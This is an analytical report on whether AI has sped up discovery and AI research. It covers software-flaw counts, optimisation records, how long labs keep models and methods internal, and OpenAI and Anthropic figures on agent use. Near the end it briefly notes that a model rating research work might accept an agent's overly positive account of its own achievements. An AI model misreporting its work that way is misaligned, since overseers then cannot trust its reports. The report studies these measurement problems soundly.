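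Totals are useful here because they include problems solved with a model's help even when the solver doesn't mention it. But they can also change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as new reporting rules. Cunningham and Rush had AI agents collect and analyse the data, and warn that mistakes probably remain after their own checks. METR publishes the work in its *Notes*, which it describes as rough and unpolished.

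They found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could exploit. The results for four widely used products were:

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Marked as AI-related in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data over the internet) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 18 confirmed, 9 more possible |
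| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 |

At its 2025 rate, cURL would have had four or five disclosures by 24 June. It had 21, not counting the 15 marked as AI-related. The labels may miss much of the AI use, or people may have searched harder without AI because they feared that attackers would use it. At Microsoft the labels are almost useless, since they cover only 1.3% of disclosures.

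The number of cURL flaws rated above the lowest severity also rose, from two of nine in all of 2025 to 14 of 36 in the first half of 2026. But only three of the 15 AI-related flaws were rated above the lowest severity, so most of the more serious flaws had no AI label.

In the first half of 2026, the security company VulnCheck counted 10% more flaws that attackers are known to have exploited than in the previous six months, while the number of all disclosed flaws grew by 45%. Attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure, so this gap may shrink. For now, counts of disclosed flaws probably overstate the growth in important discoveries.

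Mathematics probably accelerated too, though Cunningham and Rush found that harder to measure. Mathematicians posted 743 preprints in combinatorics in July 2026, about twice the monthly average for 2025, but a preprint needn't contain an important result. Lists of open problems are a better guide to importance. Ben Green keeps a list of 100, and for years people solved just under two annually. In the first eight months of 2026 they solved two and half of a third, and AI contributed to one of the full solutions and to the half. Numbers this small could easily change by chance. The much longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős also shows an acceleration, but Cunningham and Rush had to guess many of the dates from the years of the papers cited.

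### Seven records of optimisation

The third group of series matters most for AI research because it tracks optimisation. Optimisation means getting the same result with less time, computation or storage, as a better training recipe does. Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in any of the seven series.

Two of them are contests in training AI models. In the nanoGPT speedrun, participants compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the least time on eight specified chips. In an earlier study of the contest, METR (2026) found that 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of these records were credited to an AI agent alongside a human, and Cunningham and Rush counted five by August.

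The agents' ideas were useful but fairly modest. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, unnoticed by people. METR classified none of the agents' first four records as deep ideas, but found them similar to recent records by humans, so these four cases can't show that agents have shallower ideas than people. Nobody knows how closely people directed these agents or how many of their attempts failed.

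The pace of nanoGPT records is hard to interpret. Much of the early progress came from applying techniques that researchers already knew from other work. Records then nearly stopped between January and August 2025 and came regularly after that. Cunningham and Rush suggest that people may have used AI in the later period without saying so. If they did, an AI speed-up in the contest would look like ordinary human progress.

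In the CIFAR-10 speedrun, contestants try to train a program to classify small photographs with 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one chip. The company Hiverge used its AI system to cut the record by about 23%, from 2.59 seconds to roughly two. The improvement was real, but not unusually large for this contest. Someone has also claimed a time of 1.828 seconds with help from Claude Fable, but the organisers haven't acknowledged it, and the program may exploit loopholes in the rules.

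Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, has the cleanest long series of measurements. An outside tester runs 20,000 games between each development version and the same older version on the same machine, so any gain must come from the software. Stockfish improved by about 675 Elo points (the standard measure of chess strength) between 2013 and 2026, or around 50 a year, with no sign of acceleration. Developers credited a language model in only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

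The other four series are:

- Gurobi, a commercial program for planning problems such as scheduling, whose annual releases from 2022 to 2025 were 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster than the one before;
- MIPLIB, a public library of similar problems, where the largest waves of improved solutions came in 2019 and 2020;
- the Hutter Prize for compressing a fixed piece of Wikipedia, which nobody has won since October 2023;
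- the matrix-multiplication exponent, which describes how quickly the work of multiplying two matrices grows with their size, and whose best proven value has fallen by only 0.0024 since 2010.

None of this rules out a moderate speed-up. Stockfish usually gains about 29 points in seven months. If AI had made its developers 20% faster from January 2026, Stockfish would have gained about 35, which would be indistinguishable from an ordinary good year. Several of the other series provide even less evidence about 2026. Gurobi's last release in the data came out in 2025, and the Hutter Prize and the exponent change so rarely that a few months without a record mean little.

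### Four explanations

Cunningham and Rush find the flat rate of progress in optimisation somewhat puzzling. In January 2026, a group led by Yuksekgonul reported beating the best known results on all five optimisation problems it tried, using a simple model and very little computing power. If records were that easy to beat, other people should have been beating them on many other problems. Cunningham and Rush offer four possible reasons why some fields sped up more than others.

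One difference is that people may have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities than on using it to improve chess engines. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in free use of its Mythos Preview model for finding and fixing flaws.

Another possible explanation is that some kinds of discovery are easier for a model, either because its developer trained it more on them or because of the nature of the problems. A program with a million lines of code may contain hundreds of separate flaws, and an agent can find one without finding the rest, while a new optimisation record has to beat every earlier result, including years of work by specialists.

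The third is disclosure. Companies may keep some discoveries confidential, which Cunningham and Rush consider plausible for methods of training AI. But in security, someone who finds a flaw usually reports it to the software's maintainers so they can fix it and then tell the public. This difference could make security seem to have sped up more than AI research even if both had sped up equally.

The last is data quality, because wrong dates or many missing discoveries in a series can hide a real change of pace. The problem is most obvious in mathematics, where the public list of Erdős problems records when someone updated the list, which may be decades after the problem was solved.

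### Does secrecy explain the flat record?

Secrecy fits the two AI contests reasonably well. An employee of a leading developer who finds a faster way to train models can't enter it in the nanoGPT speedrun without revealing it to competitors. Ideas do move between the contest and commercial models, though. The Muon optimiser, which adjusts a model's weights during training, began in the speedrun, and the Chinese developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used it. Gains inside companies also might not appear in any of the seven series. For example, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped make its text generation over 15% more efficient, and Google DeepMind has reported savings from its AlphaEvolve system.

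But secrecy can't easily explain why Stockfish, Gurobi and the matrix-multiplication exponent are flat. The leading AI developers don't sell chess engines or planning software. The algorithms behind the best exponents are too slow for matrices of any practical size, so hiding a better one would bring no advantage. Announcing a new record in any of these areas would bring an AI developer publicity and lose it very little, and developers have been keen to announce such mathematical results. Gurobi keeps some secrets of its own, but it wants customers to know when its software gets faster.

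If AI had made optimisation much faster in general, and companies hid only the part that is useful for training models, these three series should have risen. They are flat, which makes this story noticeably less likely but is far from a refutation, especially as the data for 2026 are so thin. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose a reader initially thinks this story and the alternative, that AI hasn't yet sped up optimisation much, are equally likely. If the chance of three flat series is 40% under the first story and 95% under the second, seeing them should lower the reader's probability for the first from 50% to about 30%.

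The three series count against secrecy as the only explanation, but they are almost no evidence against a combination of secrecy and uneven spending. AI developers may be spending heavily on agents that improve their own training methods and hiding the results, while hardly anybody spends much on agents for chess engines. The Stockfish series would then be flat because of low spending, and the public record of training methods would be flat because of secrecy.

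Tests with known budgets give some idea of how much spending matters. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect let two agents work for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. They made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 hours of chip time. The better agent's solution needed 2,930 steps, compared with the human baseline of 2,990.

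That lead had disappeared by the time of a larger comparison, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, when the human record stood at 2,600 steps. The company ran 18 models on the task 153 times from a baseline of 3,290 steps. The best, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 after nearly nine days of work, which closed 82% of the gap to the human record. Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39%. So agents can make substantial progress on this kind of problem when someone pays for it, which is evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. But they didn't beat the record, and the people who set it may have used AI themselves.

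On this small task, Fable 5 did much better than Opus 4.8, the model that replaces it for flagged requests. Anthropic's limits on Fable 5, which could have made public contests look slower than research inside the company, therefore can't have affected most of its work here. They might matter more for large-scale training.

Even without secrecy, small contests may miss important discoveries. METR cites research by Gundlach and colleagues which found that the largest efficiency gains came from methods that help more as compute grows. A method that saves 40% of the compute for a model with 100 billion parameters might save none for one with 124 million, the size used in the speedrun. Only a few companies can afford to test methods at the larger scale, and those companies publish the least about them.

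Secret methods still affect the models that developers release, so a large enough speed-up should show in benchmark scores. Epoch AI found that progress in released models accelerated on three of its four measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions, but it also had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Outsiders can therefore see a real improvement in training even while public optimisation records stay flat, though this improvement dates from 2024, well before agents did much research.

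### Data that would separate the explanations

Each of the four explanations predicts something different, and some of the predictions would be fairly cheap to check:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Spending | Stockfish speeds up once someone spends heavily on agents to improve it |
| Difficulty | With equal budgets, agents find many software flaws but few optimisations |
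| Disclosure | Gains recorded inside companies speed up while public ones don't |
| Data quality | Better dates and fuller records reveal an acceleration that the current data miss |

Outsiders can test the effects of spending and difficulty without any company's cooperation. They could give the same agents the same budget for Stockfish, the nanoGPT speedrun and cURL, and publish both failures and successes. They would also need to know what human progress costs. The Decoder reports that METR has made a start with nanoGPT, estimating that each 1% gain in speed takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. METR based this figure on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates. It stresses that the figure is very uncertain, and the contributors said most of their time went into ideas that failed.

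Improving the data mostly requires better record-keeping. Contest organisers could ask participants how they used AI, how much computing power they used and when they first had the idea. The answers would help show whether hidden AI work contributed to the steady run of nanoGPT records since September 2025.

Disclosure is the only one of the four that outsiders can't test on their own. To help without publishing its methods, a company could keep a log of every change that made training more efficient, with the date, the share of compute saved, the scale at which staff tested it, and whether a person or an agent proposed it. A competitor would learn very little from an entry such as "3 March, 4% saved, proposed by an agent". With a few years of entries, outsiders could check whether the gains had become larger or more frequent and whether agents proposed a growing share of the changes.

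A company could also compare its log with the public contests. If its staff had already been using six of the ideas in the last ten nanoGPT records, for eight months on average, that would be direct evidence that the public record lags behind private knowledge. The company could report this without revealing any unpublished methods. If the staff recognised none of the ideas, secrecy would be a less likely explanation for the flat public record, at least for methods that work on small models.

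## Case histories: how long methods and models stayed internal

AI developers rarely publish the date on which their staff began using a method or a model. In three cases, companies have given enough dates for at least a rough estimate of the disclosure lag:

| Case | First internal use | When the public learned of it | Lag | What stayed secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | September 2022 or earlier | March 2023 | Six months or more | The model's size, data, compute and training method |
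| AlphaEvolve's rule for scheduling jobs in Google's data centres | May 2024 or earlier | 14 May 2025 | More than a year | The agent's full code, though Google printed the rule itself |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 26 March 2026, through a leak | 30 days | The training recipe and the research behind the model's gains |

The evidence on GPT-4 is second-hand. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, write that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before releasing the model in March 2023. A version of it must therefore have existed by about September 2022. On this account, OpenAI delayed the release mainly for safety, although "iteration" could also include ordinary product work. OpenAI left the training method out of the technical report mainly because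 of competition, and it set no date for disclosing it.

OpenAI's 2025 mathematics model is missing from the table because its dates are too vague. The model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Delaney and Acharya wrote that August that OpenAI would not release it for months. They treated it as separate from GPT-5, while Field and colleagues call it a version of GPT-5, and neither account dates its first internal use. The case still shows that the public can learn what a model can do long before anyone outside the company can use it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's announcements were a better guide to its progress than tests of its released models.

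### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind agent that searches for better algorithms. A person gives it a working program, marks the parts it may change, and writes a function that scores any version of the program automatically. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. It picks some earlier versions of the program, with their scores, from a database.
2. It puts them into a prompt that asks a Gemini model for an improvement.
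3. It applies the model's edits and runs the new version.
4. It adds the new version and its score to the database.

A fast model supplies many of the ideas, and a stronger model supplies fewer but better ones. Every score comes from running the program, so a bad suggestion usually wastes only one trial. The method doesn't work for problems that need a person to judge the result or carry out an experiment by hand.

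Google used an early version to improve Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job even if most of its processors are idle, so that processing capacity goes to waste. AlphaEvolve found this rule for scoring the machines that could take a job:

$$s = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the share of the machine's free processing capacity that the job would use, and $m$ is the share of its free memory. Borg favours the machine with the highest $s$. The sum of the two ratios is smallest when $c$ and $m$ are equal, so the rule favours machines where the job would use up both resources evenly.

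Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 4 GB of memory. On a machine with 8 free cores and 16 GB of free memory, it would use a quarter of each, for a score of −2.5. On a machine with 4 free cores and 32 GB, it would use half the cores but only an eighth of the memory, for a score of about −4.9. Borg would choose the first machine, because the second would be left with plenty of memory but few cores to use it.

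*AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's post announcing the agent, reports that a data-centre scheduling rule the agent found had been in production for over a year and recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute. Google DeepMind did not explain why it waited to announce the agent. Safety testing is an unlikely reason, since the rule was already running across all of Google's data centres. The company may have wanted to keep the agent from competitors. It may also have needed the time to turn an early success into a general system. It later tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems, and the agent matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

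The agent also helped train Gemini, the model it runs on. It sped up a kernel (a small, specialised program that runs on an AI chip) by an average of 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google DeepMind dated this work only as "over the past year", so the lag could be anything from a few weeks to about a year.

### What Google published and what it kept

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the agent of the same name, includes an outline of the search loop, an example prompt and the complete code of the scheduling rule. The section on Gemini explains the problem the agent solved: how to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller blocks, or tiles, that suit the chip. The paper doesn't print the rule the agent found for choosing the tiles.

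Google may have kept its tiling rule unpublished to protect its training methods. But the rule is specific to Google's own chips and software, so it might have been of little use to a competitor, and the researchers may have thought it too specialised to publish.

Outsiders could evidently use the description of the agent. By October 2025, five months after the announcement, other researchers had published *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source agent of the same kind. Google Cloud's customers got AlphaEvolve itself later, in a private preview on 9 December 2025, according to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). It became generally available in July 2026, more than two years after Google had started using the agent's first results.

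Google disclosed one AlphaEvolve result before the chip that would use it was ready. AlphaEvolve had removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. The disclosure gave competitors very little, because Google's ordinary design software had independently found the same improvement.

Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve performed better with stronger language models. A company that runs such an agent on an unreleased model may therefore be getting better results than outsiders can infer from published work.

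The announcement and the paper give different figures for how much engineering time the agent saves. According to the announcement, the agent cuts the time needed to optimise a kernel from "weeks of expert effort" to days. The paper, dated two days later, gives the original time as "several months" of engineering. The figures may refer to different kernels, but a reader calculating the productivity uplift would get an answer several times larger from the paper than from the announcement, and would have no way to check either.

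### What outsiders missed in AlphaEvolve's first year

In April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models, which had memorised so much, hadn't "made a single new discovery" as far as he knew. Cunningham and Rush quote him as one of many people who noticed this at the time. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule had by then been running in Google's data centres for about a year, but Google didn't announce it until the following month. The rule also couldn't have shown up in the seven public optimisation records that Cunningham and Rush collected, because none of those records covers data-centre scheduling.

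Secrecy wasn't the only reason people overlooked such discoveries. Google DeepMind had publicly reported in 2023 that a language model had helped discover something new in mathematics.

The hidden gains were also small. If Google's training methods were otherwise becoming twice as efficient every year, savings of 0.7% and 1% would together equal about nine days of progress. An outsider who didn't know about AlphaEvolve would have missed that AI was already improving Google's systems, but their estimate of how fast those systems were improving would have been only slightly off.

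### Claude Mythos Preview

The case with the clearest dates is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave its staff an early version on 24 February 2026, after its first 24-hour check of whether a model might damage the company's internal systems. Anthropic's risk report from the same month discussed no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, so readers could not learn from it that the company already had a stronger one.

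On 26 March, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had left descriptions of the model in a publicly searchable data store. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed, called it "a step change" in performance and said that some customers were already testing it. The company published the system card on 7 April, 42 days after staff began using the model.

The leak probably didn't shorten the lag by much, because the exposed files included a draft blog post about the model, and companies don't usually draft announcements of things they mean to keep secret. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, days later, the company also accidentally released the code behind Claude Code, a coding tool it already sold. Both leaks came from mistakes in handling files, so we can't infer much from them about how long Anthropic wanted to wait.

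A competitor could learn a method from a leak without the method becoming public. Delaney and Acharya describe how a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and obtained information about how its researchers design models.

Anthropic decided against general release largely because Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to partners who would use it for defence. That is a safety reason for restricting access, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic hadn't announced the model by the time of the leak, when staff had been using it for 30 days and some customers were already testing it.

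Even after the announcement, Anthropic did not publish the most important part of the method. On its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models were improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it divided the series into earlier and later periods. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that human research had produced the gains it could identify, without significant help from AI. It called this finding its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public, because the details were "research-sensitive". It gave outside reviewers more detail.

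This case is unusual because the secrecy keeps outsiders from checking a modest claim about AI, that it had not caused the jump. If Anthropic was right, publishing the method would have helped to show it. If Anthropic had underestimated how much earlier models helped its researchers, its readers would have made the same mistake and been unable to discover it.

The wait for the Mythos Preview system card may have kept outsiders from overestimating what the model could do. Soon after staff started using it, several people claimed that it had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than they had seemed or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only the positive claims, so it may have missed contributions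 that nobody noticed.

The general public first got a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026), 15 weeks after staff had begun using Mythos Preview. But Fable 5 was built on a newer model, according to Anthropic's system card, so the June release did not make Mythos Preview itself public.

### How a lag distorts an outside estimate

Secret methods and secret models mislead outsiders in different ways. AlphaEvolve's kernel slightly sped up Gemini's training whether or not outsiders knew about it, and a released model could benefit. Outsiders could see the result but would probably attribute it to people or chips. A model that is kept internal doesn't affect public benchmark scores, so outsiders underestimate how capable the company's best system is.

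The size of that error depends on the length of the lag and on how fast capability is growing. If capability doubles every $T$ months and the public is $L$ months behind, the public level is too low by a factor of

$$2^{L/T}$$

If capability doubles every four months and the public is always three months behind, the publicly known level is lower than the actual level by a factor of $2^{3/4}$, or about 1.68. Outsiders still measure the right growth rate, because a constant delay moves every point on their graph three months later without changing the slope.

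A changing lag distorts the slope. Suppose the true doubling time stays at four months while the lag grows by three months over a year. Outsiders then see only nine months of progress in twelve. Nine months contain 2.25 doublings, so outsiders calculate a doubling time of 12/2.25, or 5.3 months. If the lag instead shrinks by three months, they see fifteen months of progress in a year and calculate 3.2 months. A company that starts to release its models sooner can therefore seem to be speeding up when its rate of progress hasn't changed.

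A constant lag, such as DeepMind's embargo would create, also hides part of any acceleration. If a company's true pace rises steadily over a year from its normal rate to twice that rate, an observer who is four months behind sees, at the end of the year, the pace of the eighth month, which is 1.67 times normal. Real observers do worse, because they can't measure the pace at a single moment. If they average over the latest six months they can see, they get 1.42 times normal. The four hidden months also contain as much progress as the company would have made in more than seven months at its old pace.

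These figures are illustrations that treat capability as a single, smoothly growing quantity, which it isn't. They do show why lags measured in months can mislead when the pace of progress has changed. In 2025, Delaney and Acharya cited METR's estimate that the length of software tasks AI could handle was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, public capability would fall behind internal capability by a factor of 1.8 during GPT-4's six months before release. If capability doubled every four months in 2026, the shorter wait of 15 weeks between staff access to Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 would leave the public behind by the same factor.

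An outsider who accepted Anthropic's benchmark scores in April was much closer to the true level than one who trusted only independent tests of public models, though this meant relying on the company's word. At a four-month doubling time, the 30 days before the leak correspond to growth by a factor of only about 1.2.

A model's effect on research becomes visible later than the model itself. Anthropic noted in the Mythos Preview system card that any speed-up measured by then came from earlier models, since it had not yet observed how much Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors. Suppose a company's staff begin using a strong research model in January, finish a successor with its help in July, and release the successor in October. Outsiders who learned about the research model in February would still have to wait until October to see its effect on the company's pace.

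### Secrets that have not come out

Any list of known lags leaves out the methods that companies are still hiding, and these probably include many of those with the longest lags. As an extreme example, suppose companies start using one new method each month for two years, and disclose half of the methods after three months of use and the other half after thirty. At the end of the two years, none of the second half has been disclosed, so every method outsiders know about has a lag of three months, although the true average is 16.5 months.

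Many cases could be missing. Delaney and Acharya report that in July 2025 a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Many of these may have been minor variants or failed experiments, but one company's leaked models still far outnumber the well-dated case histories from the whole industry.

Companies date only some of the methods and models they disclose, and those cases are not a random sample. Google had a good reason to mention that its scheduling rule had been running for over a year, because a year without trouble makes a data-centre product more appealing. Anthropic gave the date of Mythos Preview's first internal use while explaining a new safety check. A company has less reason to date a method that merely saved some compute, and may never describe it. Some of the longest lags could therefore be due more to a lack of interest in writing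 papers than to competition.

The lags in these three cases may not be typical, because famous cases are famous partly for their importance. They would be too long for ordinary work if companies hide their best methods longest, and too short if companies rush to announce their best results for publicity, as they tend to with mathematics. Three cases are too few to tell which effect is stronger.

### Whether lags are growing

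The lags in the table were at least six months for GPT-4, more than a year for the method and one month for Mythos Preview. They don't form a trend, because one is for a method and the other two are for models. The public learned of Mythos Preview much sooner than it had learned of GPT-4, but got less access to it. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4, while Anthropic decided after testing Mythos Preview not to release it generally. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available.

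Even a long list of cases would be biased towards showing that lags are shrinking, whatever companies are doing now, because recent methods with long lags are not public yet. A method that staff first used in January 2026 and that was public by November has a lag of at most ten months, while one from January 2022 could have stayed secret for four years and still be on the list.

Future lags may be longer. Google DeepMind introduced its six-month embargo on certain papers during the period these cases cover. Delaney and Acharya expect the gap between internal and public models to widen as models get better at research. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves. But developers need revenue, and they can't earn it from a model that nobody outside the company can use. AlphaEvolve eventually went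 on general sale.

A company could provide better evidence without describing any of its methods. For each year, it could publish the number of methods its staff adopted for training models and the share it disclosed within twelve months of adoption. If the share fell from 40% for methods adopted in 2025 to 20% for those adopted in 2026, disclosure would have become slower. The comparison would be fair because both groups would have had the same amount of time to be disclosed. The company would have to use the same definition of a method each year, since it could otherwise change the result by counting more trivial improvements.

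## Evidence from inside: interviews, staff surveys and company figures

People who work at AI companies know about methods and models that outsiders can't list, let alone date. Field and colleagues interviewed some of them in August and September 2025. A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic each published figures on how much of their own research AI does.

### What researchers expect companies to keep

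Field and colleagues invited 182 AI researchers, and 25 agreed to an interview of 40 to 60 minutes. Seven worked at one of the leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or nonprofits. One question was whether companies would deploy a model or keep it internal if it could significantly speed up AI research.

Of the 20 who answered clearly, ten expected companies to keep it internal and four expected a public release. The other six gave mixed answers, and three of them thought it would vary by company. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for the looser prediction that companies or governments would increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use.

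The researchers gave these reasons, and the same person could give reasons on both sides:

| Reason | Favours | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | Internal use | 12 |
| Limited compute | Internal use | 10 |
| Security and fear of copying | Internal use | 6 |
| Need for revenue and investment | Public release | 10 |
| Government intervention | Public release | 7 |
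| Business model and culture | Public release | 6 |
| Value of customers' specialised uses | Public release | 4 |
| Secrets leak anyway | Public release | 3 |

The compute argument for keeping a model internal has little to do with secrecy. Chips used to serve customers can't run experiments at the same time, and one participant guessed that $100,000 of compute might buy research worth $1 million in salaries. A company that kept a model internal for this reason could announce it freely, although outsiders still couldn't test it.

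A start-up founder thought people overrate the chance that companies will keep such models secret. He argued that holding a model back is expensive and that companies that need to raise billions every year have to show investors growing revenue. Another participant expected a compromise in which companies keep a large model and sell smaller ones distilled from it. Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 with limits on AI development work loosely resembled this compromise.

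The sample was small and far from random. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations, and people who accept an invitation to discuss automated AI research probably take the idea more seriously than those who decline. Even in a random sample, an even split among 20 people would be compatible with a true share from about 27% to 73%. The first author alone developed the categories for the reasons, and Claude sorted each transcript by whether the speaker expected internal or public deployment.

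A more basic limit is that employees owe their companies confidentiality. Anonymity lets them give opinions without fear for their jobs, but it doesn't free them to describe an unpublished method or say how much faster their team has become. They can mostly offer forecasts. Researchers at the leading companies tended to see a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One participant attributed the difference to company researchers' first-hand experience of fast progress. Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to please investors. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because an employee who has seen an impressive secret result may sound just like one who has absorbed colleagues' optimism.

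### OpenAI's agent-workdays

One participant told Field and colleagues that the most useful evidence would come from measuring uplift directly at the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, went some way towards that. It includes these figures:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Agent work for every human workday, mid-August | 3.1 eight-hour workdays |
| Median researcher's use of agents, mid-August | more than $600 a day |
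| Use at the 90th percentile | more than $7,000 a day |
| Successful 4–8 hour tasks in which a human intervened, previous six months | more than half |

An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, whatever it produces. A researcher who gives the same bug to four agents and keeps the best repair has used four times as much agent time for one repair. But an agent may write in an hour what would take a person a day, so the ratio could overstate or understate agents' contribution. The ratio has grown quickly, since agents' total running time was still below human working time before June. Pistillo and colleagues quote a higher ratio for OpenAI, 5.7, which may come from a later date or a different way of counting.

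The ratio is also an average over very uneven use. Spending at the 90th percentile was roughly 12 times the median. If nine researchers each used one agent-workday a day and a tenth researcher used 22, the average would be 3.1, about three times what most of the group used. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

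OpenAI calculated the spending at the prices it charges customers, which may differ from its own costs. This makes it harder to calculate one of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose, the share of AI research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, rather than people. For example, if a researcher costs $2,000 a day and agents cost $600 at customer prices, the agents make up 23% of the total, but only 9% if running them costs OpenAI $200.

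In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly. Researchers with more compute would run more experiments even without a coding agent. The measure also gives equal weight to an experiment that tests a new idea and one that repeats an old run with a different setting.

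The task results come closer to measuring research. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several of these groups. The analysis covers only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish. That probably leaves out many open-ended research questions, where success is hardest to judge and agents may do worst. The interventions are also hard to interpret, because one could be a one-word correction or an hour spent fixing the agent's mistakes.

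Ramez Naam, a technology writer, was less impressed. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published the same month, he read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. A general rise across several groups is compatible with little change in some of them. But a flat success rate wouldn't prove that agents had stopped improving. Researchers tend to hand over harder work as their tools get better, and two tasks that each take a person six hours can differ greatly in difficulty. The rate could also rise without the agents improving, if researchers learned which requests work. Giving old and new agents the same set of tasks would remove both problems.

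OpenAI announced in the same post that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had met the goal according to its own metrics. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of the text that agents wrote, but this doesn't show that agents contribute little to planning, because a decision to abandon a project might take one sentence even if the project's code runs to a hundred pages.

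Some of the less formal evidence may be more convincing. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help in one of OpenAI's main support channels, and as far as the company knew, those requests hadn't moved to another channel run by people. One team stopped holding office hours. Nobody set up the channel to measure AI progress, so staff had little reason to make the number look good. The decline suggests that agents had relieved a bottleneck, but it doesn't show how much time that saved or whether models improved any faster.

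Outsiders can't recalculate these results without OpenAI's session logs, task outcomes and compute records. But OpenAI used a taxonomy published by Epoch AI to sort agents' work into the phases of AI research, and another company could sort its own logs the same way. OpenAI plans to keep publishing such figures while protecting "security and proprietary information". It also warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these metrics, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

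### Anthropic's automation index

Eleven days later, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives a single number for how much of the company's AI research Claude does. It also includes measurements of how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its compute.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains how the index works. Anthropic rated the work in its internal records, including Slack messages and other documents, on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution with no human involved. At AL3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

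By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research work, up from under 1% in February. It collaborated on at least another 64% without leading it. Anthropic found no area of this research in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

A scale with steps can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose in February Claude could do 45% of each of 100 similar tasks from a high-level prompt, and by August it could do 55% of 26 of them and 45% of the rest. An index that counts the tasks where Claude does most of the work would rise from 0 to 26%, while Claude's average share of the work would rise only from 45% to 47.6%. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's case was this extreme, but the rise from under 1% to 26% doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful.

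Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A model might overrate work that resembles its own, or accept an agent's overly positive account of what it achieved. The February figure was too low for a large constant error to explain the rise, provided that Anthropic rated both months in the same way. If the rater had always mistaken a tenth of the work that Claude didn't lead for work that Claude led, the February figure would have been about 10%. An error that grew could explain part of the rise, because far more tasks were probably close to the line between collaborating and leading by August.

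The choice of records could matter as much as the choice of rater. Agents leave long written records, while a researcher may mention an idea over lunch and leave no record of it. If the index gives more weight to work that produces more text, it will overstate Claude's share. It would understate that share if it missed work that agents did but nobody discussed on Slack.

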